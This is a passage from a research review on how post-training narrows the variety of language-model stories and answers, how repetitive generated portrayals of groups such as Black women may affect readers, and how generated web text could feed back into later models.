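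Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among raters can become a large majority in a model's output. They trained three models to favour one side in everyday decisions, such as personal choice over loyalty to a group. The models soon took that side on nearly all the questions held back from training. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when the prompt explicitly told them to. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which of two answers expressed the side described in the prompt.

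If storylines behave the same way, heavy training towards one plot could make other plots hard to get even when a user asks for them. However, the researchers made their training deliberately one-sided and used multiple-choice questions. In free-form answers, the ability to argue the other side lasted longer before declining. Companies train on a mixture of aims, so their models may lose much less.

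### A preference for familiar text

Raters can also favour a common plot without caring about plots at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and they use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

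*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*)

where *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is how good the answer really is and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this into the earlier formula produces the factor exp(α log *p*₀(*y*) / β), which equals *p*₀(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The starting model already supplies one *p*₀(*y*), so the result is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^γ exp(*r*ₜᵣᵤₑ(*y*) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

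Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. When several stories are equally good, the quality factor cancels out and only the power changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them increases the large shares at the expense of the small ones. A low sampling temperature has a similar effect, but here the change is built into the model.

If α is three times β, γ is 4. Raising the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, which become about 87, 11 and 2 per cent when rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. The table compares this with a second group whose four storylines started with more even shares. The effective number is how many equally common storylines would give the same variety, calculated as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits.

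| Group | Shares before | Shares after | Effective number before | Effective number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed at the start | 50 / 30 / 20 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Nearly even at the start | 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 46 / 22 / 22 / 9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Both groups went through the same operation, but the skewed group lost far more of its variety. Its most common plot began 1.7 times as common as the next and ended 7.7 times as common. In the other group, that ratio grew from 1.2 to about 2. A training process that does not depend on race could therefore widen an existing gap between the stories about Black women and those about white women.

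*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typicality. It is weaker evidence that they reward familiarity itself, because a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one. We also can't use the estimates to work out γ for a real model, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and because β varies between projects.

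For storylines, the power applies to each particular text, not to the plot as a whole. Suppose family stories make up 60 per cent of the total, spread over six texts with 10 per cent each, while struggle stories make up 40 per cent, in two texts with 20 per cent each. After the fourth power, struggle has 84 per cent. The rarer plot becomes dominant because people tell it in nearly the same words every time. The shares in the table therefore hold only if each storyline is spread over its texts in a similar way. A portrayal that has settled into fixed wording may have an advantage beyond how often it occurs.

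### Before and after post-training

In an early study of lost variety, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had versions of a small LLaMA model write 16 summaries of each Reddit post. The summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning on human preferences than after supervised fine-tuning alone. But there was no meaningful difference in a measure of how much the summaries contradicted one another.

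When Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty, variety fell further. According to the formula, the stronger penalty should have kept the model closer to its starting point and preserved more variety. But the formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training may finish somewhere else.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, examined how much post-training narrows models' answers and which answers become rarer. They asked base and post-trained versions of models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, using 64 different wordings 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. The base models gave the most varied answers. Post-trained models of about the same size gave a narrower range, and larger post-trained models a narrower range still. Renewable energy became a much more common answer, while alternative economic systems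 and social or political change became rarer.

Base models also produce more irrelevant text, which can look like variety. Peter and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only keywords that named solutions. But post-trained answers were shorter, which left less room for a second or third idea and may explain some of the loss of variety.

The paper describes renewable energy as about 45 times more likely to appear in the large post-trained models than in the small base models. This is a ratio of odds, which can make a change in frequency sound larger than it is. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent of answers. The topic would still appear about 4.6 times as often.

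Peter and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about poverty and homelessness. The average distance between keywords fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The post-trained models mentioned job retraining and universal basic income more often, and pension reform and changes to how landlords operate less often. The odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by a factor of about 22. For these questions the researchers compared small base models only with large post-trained ones, so the difference in size may account for part of the change.

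Policies suggest who needs help and why, even though they are not portrayals of people. Retraining suggests that poor people lack skills, landlord reform suggests that tenants lack protection, and a basic income suggests that poor people simply lack money. If post-training can make one of these views of poor people rarer in answers about policy, it could plausibly do the same in stories.

Nuclear power became rarer after post-training in the eight families, but appeared much more often in the answers of newer commercial models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano. A simple preference for the familiar doesn't explain this difference, which may come from companies' choices of training data or ratings.

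### Which stage narrows the stories

The best evidence about stories comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers used a small version of Olmo 3, whose developers release a copy of the model from every stage of training. They collected 16 stories for each creative-writing prompt. The effective number of different stories, judged by meaning, was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished assistants.

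Another model also judged those assistants' stories better than the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. In one line of assistants, the wording grew more varied even as the content grew more alike, with a measure of distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who checked only for repeated phrases might conclude that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of Olmo 3 assistants, one trained to reason at length before answering and the other to answer directly. They measured how much variety in meaning each training stage removed or restored across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories.

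| Stage | Reasoning assistant | Direct assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

The reasoning assistant had lost most of its variety before preference training began. Typicality bias among raters cannot directly explain that loss, because raters don't compare answers during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the loss came from the sample answers used in that stage, which only two other models had produced. The direct assistant started from the reasoning assistant's supervised version and recovered a good part of the lost variety after training on a broader set of answers.

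Supervised training does not necessarily narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the output can end up either less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data. But when the sample answers come from other assistants, they may already reflect those assistants' preference training. A new model could then learn the familiar plot from them without any rater choosing it again.

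### Why different companies' models agree

Post-training can also make two companies' models more alike, even if the companies have no contact. Suppose both models start by using three plots in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of their stories. If each writes one story, the plots match 38 per cent of the time. If post-training raises each share to the fourth power and rescales the results to total 100 per cent, the plots match 76 per cent of the time. The models become more alike only if the same plot is the most common in both. If one began with more stories about struggle and the other with more about fresh starts, the same operation would make them less alike.

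Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) called the agreement between models an *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers by cosine similarity. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

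The similarity scores exaggerate how similar the models' ideas are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. One answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7 because they answered the same request in a similar style. Pairs from the original study still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

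Schaeffer and colleagues then had a model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2 per cent of answers from the 43 models in the original study. Jiang and colleagues had described a second cluster around weaving, but only 3.3 per cent of the original answers used it. One metaphor dominated, and the many others were rare.

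Sharpening would produce that pattern, but human writing might show it too, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team has human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but dropped the effort because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a chatbot. The cause of the agreement is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and training on generated text, but they tested neither.

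*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the range of factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Every model's range was narrower than that of the top web search results. The search results had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. But in most model families, newer versions were more varied than older ones, so models do not inevitably become narrower as companies develop them.

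Wright and colleagues did not measure overlap between companies, and a wider range of facts about the Berlin Wall does not necessarily mean a wider range of heroines in stories. Their work on countries is more relevant to portrayals. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language, and no country showed the reverse. If stories follow the same pattern, the dominant portrayal of a group may be the one most common in English, even if people in the group's own country usually portray the group differently.

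### What is left after the insults go

Developers also train models not to insult people, and this can raise the share of a flattering portrayal without anyone favouring it. In a hypothetical base model, 40 per cent of stories about a group are insulting, 30 per cent praise its resilience, and two other plots account for 15 per cent each. If training removes the insults and changes nothing else, resilience rises to 50 per cent and the other plots to 25 per cent each. If these shares are then raised to the fourth power and rescaled to total 100 per cent, resilience reaches 89 per cent.

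Training can also weaken an insulting association in some contexts but not others. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and standard American English, and tested which adjectives they linked with each speaker. The models linked speakers of African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", but mostly used favourable words when a prompt mentioned Black people directly. Training on human feedback had weakened the hostile stereotypes in answers about Black people, but not those attached to the dialect.

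That study tested adjectives, not plots, in models from 2023 or earlier, but its results suggest that polite answers about a named group are poor evidence that training has removed the older associations. *StereoTales* also supports this conclusion, since it found harmful associations in recent models' stories. If training had filtered out the rude words, that would explain why the stereotypes in *Marked Personas* were mostly neutral or complimentary.

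*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a conceptual paper by Dhingra (2026), describes a conflict between safety, which calls for answers that stay the same however a user phrases the request, and fair representation, which calls for answers that vary as much as people do. A developer who finds one reliably inoffensive way of writing about a group makes the answers consistent but gives up some of the variety that fair representation needs. It isn't known whether this is how Ana came to be so admirable. Raters may have rewarded stories like hers because they seemed respectful, or such stories may already have been the most common in the training text.

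### Training text or post-training?

The repetition can't be divided neatly between the training text and post-training, because their effects depend on each other. In the invented example, struggle rose from 50 per cent of the stories after pretraining to 87 per cent after sharpening, but this doesn't mean that the training text contributed 50 points and post-training 37. The same sharpening raised a plot that began at 30 per cent only to 46, and it would have changed nothing if the shares had been perfectly even.

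Even the starting shares are unknown for real stories about Black and white women, because the studies that compared base models with assistants did not ask for stories about particular racial groups. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's texts about African Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. This is equally consistent with a skewed start that later training sharpened and with training text that was already more repetitive about African Americans.

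Olmo 3 would allow a direct test because its training text and the model from each stage are public. Researchers could count how often each plot appears in the training text and in stories from each version of the model. They would need to give the base model the opening lines of a story, since it may not answer a request for one.

If a general preference for familiar text is responsible, the most common plots should become even more common, the ranking of plots should stay mostly the same, and stories about Black and white heroines should lose variety to a similar degree. If raters particularly like stories about resilient Black heroines, that plot could overtake one that was more common in the base model, with no similar change for white heroines. If the sample answers are responsible, most of the change should appear during supervised fine-tuning, before raters compare any stories.

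## Whether readers and writers adopt the portrayals

Readers may not come to see Black women as generated stories portray them, even if nearly every such story about a Black woman resembles Ana's. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to read twenty stories like Ana's, twenty generated stories with varied plots, or twenty stories by human writers. A few weeks later, the researchers could ask all the participants to make up a life for a Black woman and to say whether a story about a Black accountant who paints boats seems odd.

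Published experiments have not tested whether reading short stories written by language models changes the range of lives that people can picture for a group. The closest ones used advice, games or pictures instead of stories, and measured attitudes or estimates. Experiments on biased advice and writing assistants are even less relevant, since they mostly test how readily people follow a machine.

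### Reading generated text about a group

In *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's replies could reduce prejudice about opioid addiction. Participants read a model's replies to questions from Reddit, human replies to the same questions, or nothing. In one experiment 2,141 people took part once, and in another 107 took part every day for 14 days. The researchers scored attitudes from 1 (least approving) to 5 (most approving).

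Attitudes towards treating addiction with medication improved by 0.25 points after one reading of the model's replies, compared with 0.11 among people who read nothing. In the two-week experiment, readers improved by 0.44 points and non-readers by 0.09. Attitudes towards people with the addiction were harder to change, with no significant difference between the groups in either experiment. They improved by 0.06 points after one reading and by 0.02 with no reading, and over the two weeks they worsened in both groups. The two-week experiment had only 107 people, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

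Reading the human replies once lowered attitudes towards people with the addiction by 0.11 points, more than reading the model's replies did. So a single reading can shift how people see a group, at least slightly, and a model's text may do less harm than the text it replaces. But the replies were advice about addiction, and most were presumably more about treatment than about what kind of person becomes addicted.

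Mittal and colleagues also report that people who were very approving at the start became less approving after reading the model's replies, while those who were hostile became less hostile. The replies may not have caused these changes, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between.

In *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025), Yuan, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to spend a day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver in an interactive story, which GPT-4o wrote in response to their choices. The police officer, for example, might be too busy to remember a relative's birthday. Players reported understanding the jobs significantly better afterwards. But there was no control group, so the scores may have risen for other reasons, such as players guessing what the researchers hoped for. The researchers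 also designed the stories to create empathy, whereas an ordinary request for a story doesn't ask for that. At least a few players complained in interviews that some of the stories reinforced stereotypes.

Experiments with human-written stories give a rough idea of what to expect from generated ones. In a 2016 meta-analysis of such experiments, Braddock and Dillard found that stories moved people's beliefs towards the story's message, but the effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.17.

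### Seeing generated pictures of a group

The evidence is better for pictures. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) ran four preregistered experiments (with plans published in advance) on American participants. Participants looked at six generated pictures and then estimated a percentage, which in one experiment was the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards. In that experiment, some participants saw six bearded Middle Eastern men from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Others saw Middle Eastern men with varying amounts of facial hair, from a version the researchers had adjusted. A further 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

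The uniform pictures raised estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads, and how many people in certain professions are men. They did not significantly raise estimates of how many chefs, dietitians or journalists are white. The varied pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments.

This comes close to testing whether repetition makes a group seem uniform, but the task made an effect likely. Participants described each man's facial hair just before they estimated how common beards were, so the six men were fresh in their minds. AlDahoul and colleagues also treat every lower estimate as a reduction in bias, although an estimate can be too low. A person who thinks that 80 per cent of Middle Eastern men have beards may also have no trouble picturing one without a beard.

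In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI-generated pictures of financial managers changed who people thought was likely to hold that job. The 100 participants repeatedly saw six photographs, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85 per cent of the generator's pictures. When this group repeated the task, its choices of white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The difference between these changes is about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

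We can't infer from participants' choices between faces what share of financial managers they believed to be white men. Someone who thinks white men are the largest group, at 30 per cent, could reasonably choose the white man every time. The pictures may have led some people to do this without changing their beliefs about the profession very much.

People's judgements moved towards the pictures in these experiments, but away from them in a hiring experiment. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, had 570 American adults assess job applicants. Some participants saw applications from real people mixed with applications showing generated faces, which the researchers had selected for attractiveness. These participants sent 72.5 per cent of the real candidates on to an interview, compared with 77.4 per cent among participants who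 saw only real faces. They also rated the real candidates 0.17 points less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight, so this doesn't show that the effect requires artificial faces.

Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because people judge someone against a standard they have just seen. It suggests that a flattering portrayal could do harm largely regardless of whether readers believe it. A manager who had read many stories about unbreakable Black women might think less of an ordinary Black employee by comparison. This remains a guess, because Alvero and colleagues tested faces, not characters. They also used unusually attractive pictures, so ordinary output might have less effect.

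### Following a biased system

Glickman and Sharot also studied how people learn from a system that gives biased answers. Participants looked briefly at 12 faces and decided whether they were more sad or more happy on average. They then saw the answer of a program that answered "sad" about 65 per cent of the time, although "sad" was correct only half the time. Before using the program, participants said "sad" in 49.9 per cent of cases. They averaged 56.3 per cent over 300 rounds with it and reached 61.4 per cent in the last block of rounds. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying.

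A separate group saw other people's answers and showed no significant change. The human answers were less biased, which explains part of the difference. People's beliefs about the source explain another part, because they learned less from the same program when they thought it was a person.

People were also poor at noticing the influence. In a task about moving dots, participants thought that an accurate program had affected them more than a biased one, though both had affected them equally.

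The program's answers about whether the faces are sad are presented as fact, but a short story about Ana is not a claim about Black women in general. Readers who trust a chatbot's facts have no obvious reason to trust its fiction as much. The experiment is more informative about repetition, since the bias grew gradually over hundreds of rounds.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People also write with these systems, accepting or rejecting their suggestions. In an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who had no assistant, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

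In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, people's attitudes moved towards the position the assistant favoured. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. That is larger than any attitude change that Mittal and colleagues measured, although the scales and subjects differ.

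One explanation for the shift in attitudes is that people persuade themselves by writing the view down. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, which is consistent with this explanation. But Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Self-persuasion can explain their shift only if the suggestions influenced what they wrote in their own words.

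If the same thing happens with portrayals, a pupil who edits a generated story about a Black woman may be more affected than one who only reads it. The pupil could also be affected less, because people may hold much firmer opinions about their neighbours than about standardised testing, one of the other topics in the study.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) study culture more directly in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without an assistant's suggestions. The assistant tended to suggest pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. Its suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', both in style and in how they described their own customs. An Indian writer can therefore produce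 an outsider's description of an Indian festival. But the experiment compared only what people wrote at the time, and a participant could accept a bland sentence about Diwali to save time without forgetting what the festival is like.

The same caution applies to most evidence about style. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that even people who only exchange messages with users of language models may be affected, because people tend to match one another's tone. They also cite research in which voice assistants led people to soften their accents, but someone can soften their accent for a device at home and still speak normally to friends.

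### Duration and warnings

Nearly all these experiments measured people immediately after they saw the material. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows whether the effects they found persist. The addiction study tested the effect of repeated daily reading over two weeks, not how much of that effect remains a month after the reading stops. The writing experiment with Indian and American participants did not test what people later wrote without the assistant.

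In a 2007 experiment by Appel and Richter, a story influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading, possibly because readers remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story. A single experiment with human-written fiction is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to add a delayed test to studies of generated stories.

Warnings have worked poorly so far. Digital Watch reports that telling people about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an artist had made the pictures and others that AI had, and this made no significant difference to the estimates. Glickman and Sharot, however, found that people followed a source more when it was labeled as AI. The last two results are compatible if people treat a program as an expert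 on puzzles with a right answer, but respond to a picture in the same way whoever made it.

*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. According to its summary, people made fewer biased choices when they had fewer stereotyped images to choose from, but awareness of the problem alone did not stop them from choosing "harmless" stereotypes. People would probably consider the stereotype of an admirably strong heroine harmless.

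### Three views of audiences

Media researchers have argued for decades about how much people absorb from what they watch and read. George Gerbner, who studied television at the University of Pennsylvania from the 1960s, proposed cultivation theory, which holds that years of similar programmes shape people's picture of the world, even though any single programme has little effect. He found that people who watched a lot of television were more likely to think the world was dangerous, as it appears on television.

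The effect is small. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Morgan and Shanahan found an average correlation of about 0.09 between watching television and such beliefs. Its cause is also uncertain, because some people stay in and watch television because their streets are dangerous. In a 1979 study in Toronto, Doob and Macdonald found that the link between viewing and fear of crime disappeared once they accounted for the amount of crime in people's neighbourhoods.

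Limited-effects research predicts even less influence. It began with studies of American voters in the 1940s, which found that campaigns changed few people's minds. Joseph Klapper summarised this work in 1960, arguing that mass media mostly reinforce what people already think, because people choose what to read, remember what suits them and listen to their friends. He allowed that media can have more influence on subjects people have no opinion about yet.

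In 1973 Stuart Hall, a British cultural theorist who drew on Gramsci, proposed a model of encoding and decoding in which producers put a preferred meaning into a text, and audiences can accept it, negotiate with it or reject it. He objected to treating a message as something that either works or fails. One reader of Ana's story might agree that Black women are wonderfully strong. Another might think this was true of her grandmother but has little to do with her own job in insurance. A third might reject the portrayal and conclude that chatbots can't write about a Black woman on holiday.

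Interviews about generated images support the idea that people interpret what they see through their own experience. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) describes lived experience as both a shortcut and a filter in people's interpretations. One participant feared that the images would entrench the white man as the ideal, but also thought that AI might help, having once struggled to find good pictures of people of colour for work.

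A simple calculation, which none of these theorists used, helps to compare the three views. Suppose a reader has met or read about *n* Black women, of whom *a* had lives dominated by struggle. The reader then sees *k* generated stories, *s* of them about struggle, and gives each story a weight *w* compared with a case already known. The reader's new estimate of how common such lives are is

estimate = (*a* + *ws*) / (*n* + *wk*)

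A hypothetical reader knows of 50 women, 20 of whom struggled, and so initially estimates that 40 per cent of women struggle. If the reader then sees one generated story, it is about struggle, and if the reader sees 200, 180 of them are.

| Weight of each story | After 1 story | After 200 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 40.1% | 54.3% |
| 0.01 | 40.0% | 41.9% |

All three views predict that one story will have almost no effect on this reader, but they differ on the effect of 200. Limited-effects research would suggest a result like the bottom row of the table, and cultivation theory one closer to the middle row. Hall would expect readers to be spread across the table. Some would give the stories no weight, or would treat them as evidence about chatbots rather than about women. Reading hundreds of stories could make these responses more likely, because a formula is easier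 to recognise when it is repeated.

The reader's starting knowledge matters as much as the weight. Suppose a Norwegian pupil knows of only two women from Ghana, neither of whom organised a festival. One generated story about a Ghanaian woman who did, with a weight of 0.1, raises the pupil's estimate of the share of Ghanaian women who organise festivals from zero to about 5 per cent, and 20 such stories raise it to 50 per cent. This agrees with Klapper's exception for unfamiliar subjects and suggests that researchers should look for effects among readers who know few members of the group.

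Few pupils will read 200 generated stories about Black women, but their teachers might over several years of marking, as might an editor at a website that publishes such stories. Simulations can't yet substitute for these readers. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions, but language models played all the participants.

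### Members of the portrayed group

A Black woman who reads about Ana already knows many Black women, including herself, so the story is unlikely to teach her what Black women are like. It might still add to the pressure to meet other people's expectations, which women described in the research on the Strong Black Woman.

AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow portrayals could also cause stereotype threat, though they did not test for it. In this theory, people perform worse when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced it in 1995 with experiments at Stanford University. When the researchers described a hard verbal test as a measure of ability, Black students did worse than white students with similar earlier scores. The gap largely closed when they described the test as a problem-solving exercise.

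Later research suggests that the effect of stereotype threat is smaller and less dependable than it first looked. In 2015 Flore and Wicherts combined studies of girls taking tests in mathematics and related subjects. They found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, with signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. In 2018 Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students in a preregistered study and found no overall effect. These results concern gender and mathematics, so they don't settle what happened to the Black students at Stanford, but they do make stereotype threat weak support for a claim about generated stories.

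It also fits Ana's story badly, because the story is complimentary. Small American experiments on complimentary portrayals have had mixed results. In 1999 Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady found that Asian American women did better at mathematics after a subtle reminder of their ethnicity, which Americans associate with mathematical skill. The next year Cheryan and Bodenhausen found that Asian American women did worse when the reminder drew attention to what others expected of them.

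Test scores are the wrong measure because the worry about Ana is that a woman may feel she can't admit to being tired, or may not think of painting boats as something for her. *TALES* (2025) took a more suitable approach with readers in India, who read generated stories set in places they knew. A researcher asked them whether the stories matched their experience, whether they noticed any stereotypes and whether the stories resembled one another. Such questions can show which portrayals members of a group recognise or reject. To find out whether the stories also affect them, researchers would have to give some Black women a set like Ana's and others a more varied set, then ask both groups how readily they would take a week off.

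## How generated text returns to culture and to later models

A generated story like Ana's can reach people who never use a chatbot. A teacher might put it in a worksheet, or a website might publish it, and some readers may write something similar. Companies that train language models collect web pages in bulk, so the next model may learn from both the published story and the imitations. If that model writes even more stories like Ana's, they can become a larger share of what people read and what later models learn from.

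The 2026 version of the review by Sourati and colleagues describes the return of generated text to culture and later models as a recursive feedback loop. In their view, the loop turns the loss of variety from a passive bias into "a structurally reinforced influence". The loop's strength depends partly on how much of later models' training text is generated.

### How much of the web is generated

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was 33 per cent for English-only pages and 17 per cent for pages with no English.

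These figures depend on detectors, programs that look for wording typical of language models. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any generated text to find. Their main detector flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages. It also misses some generated text, and caught only about 72.5 per cent of fully generated English text in tests. In simplified form, the correction for both errors is

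true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the detector flagged 25 per cent of English pages, the true share would be about 30 per cent. The figure for other languages is less certain, because the detector caught only 36 per cent of the generated texts in a non-English test.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same detector on Common Crawl pages and flagged only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for missed text, but doing so with the formula above would raise their figure only to about 13 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the studies used different cut-offs for flagging a page and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text.

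Studies of new pages give higher figures, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, covered 55,400 English articles and averaged the results of three detectors.

| Study | Pages counted | Share generated or AI-edited | Detector error |
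|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected in the estimate |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% false positives, not corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | As above |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | About 35% | No errors on texts over 50 words in a small test |
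| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Under 2% false positives, not corrected |

Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and that those pages are not a random sample. The share Graphite reports has stayed near half since early 2025. Its researchers did not test the detectors on chatbot drafts that a person had edited, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing.

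People also read generated pages less than these shares suggest. Visokay and colleagues found generated text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked sites but 11.6 per cent from the most central ones. Graphite reports that generated articles largely do not appear in Google's results. None of these studies counted short stories, so the generated share of new fiction about Black women could be quite different.

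### A worked example

A small model shows what the loop could do to a portrayal. All its numbers are invented except the generated share, which is Graphite's. Suppose that human writers use one portrayal of a group in 60 per cent of their stories and another in the rest. Each new language model trains only on the latest stories, half of them human and half generated. If the first portrayal's share of those stories is *x*, the model writes it with a share of

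*g*(*x*) = *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

This is the sharpening that post-training can produce, with the shares raised to the power of 2. The portrayal's share of the next round of stories is then

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *g*(*x*)

| Round | Share of all new stories | Share in the next model's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 77% |
| 2 | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% |
| Eventually | 75% | 90% |

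The common portrayal's share stops rising at 75 per cent because the model then writes that portrayal 90 per cent of the time, and the average of 60 and 90 is 75. The other portrayal falls from 40 per cent of new stories to 25 per cent. If only 24 per cent of the training text were generated, as on the web as a whole, the common portrayal would settle at about 64 per cent.

Even with stronger sharpening, the loop alone could make the common portrayal more common but not the only one. If the model used only that portrayal, the total would reach just 80 per cent, because human writers produce half the text and would still use the other portrayal in 40 per cent of theirs. A pupil who gets every story from a chatbot would come closer to seeing only one portrayal, since nine in ten of those stories would follow the common one.

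If human writers also change, moving halfway from their original 60 per cent towards whatever share they see around them, the portrayal settles at about 84 per cent of new stories. If they copied that share completely, the portrayal's share would keep rising towards 100 per cent. It would rise much faster if people stopped writing, from 60 per cent to 69, then 84, 96 and 99.8.

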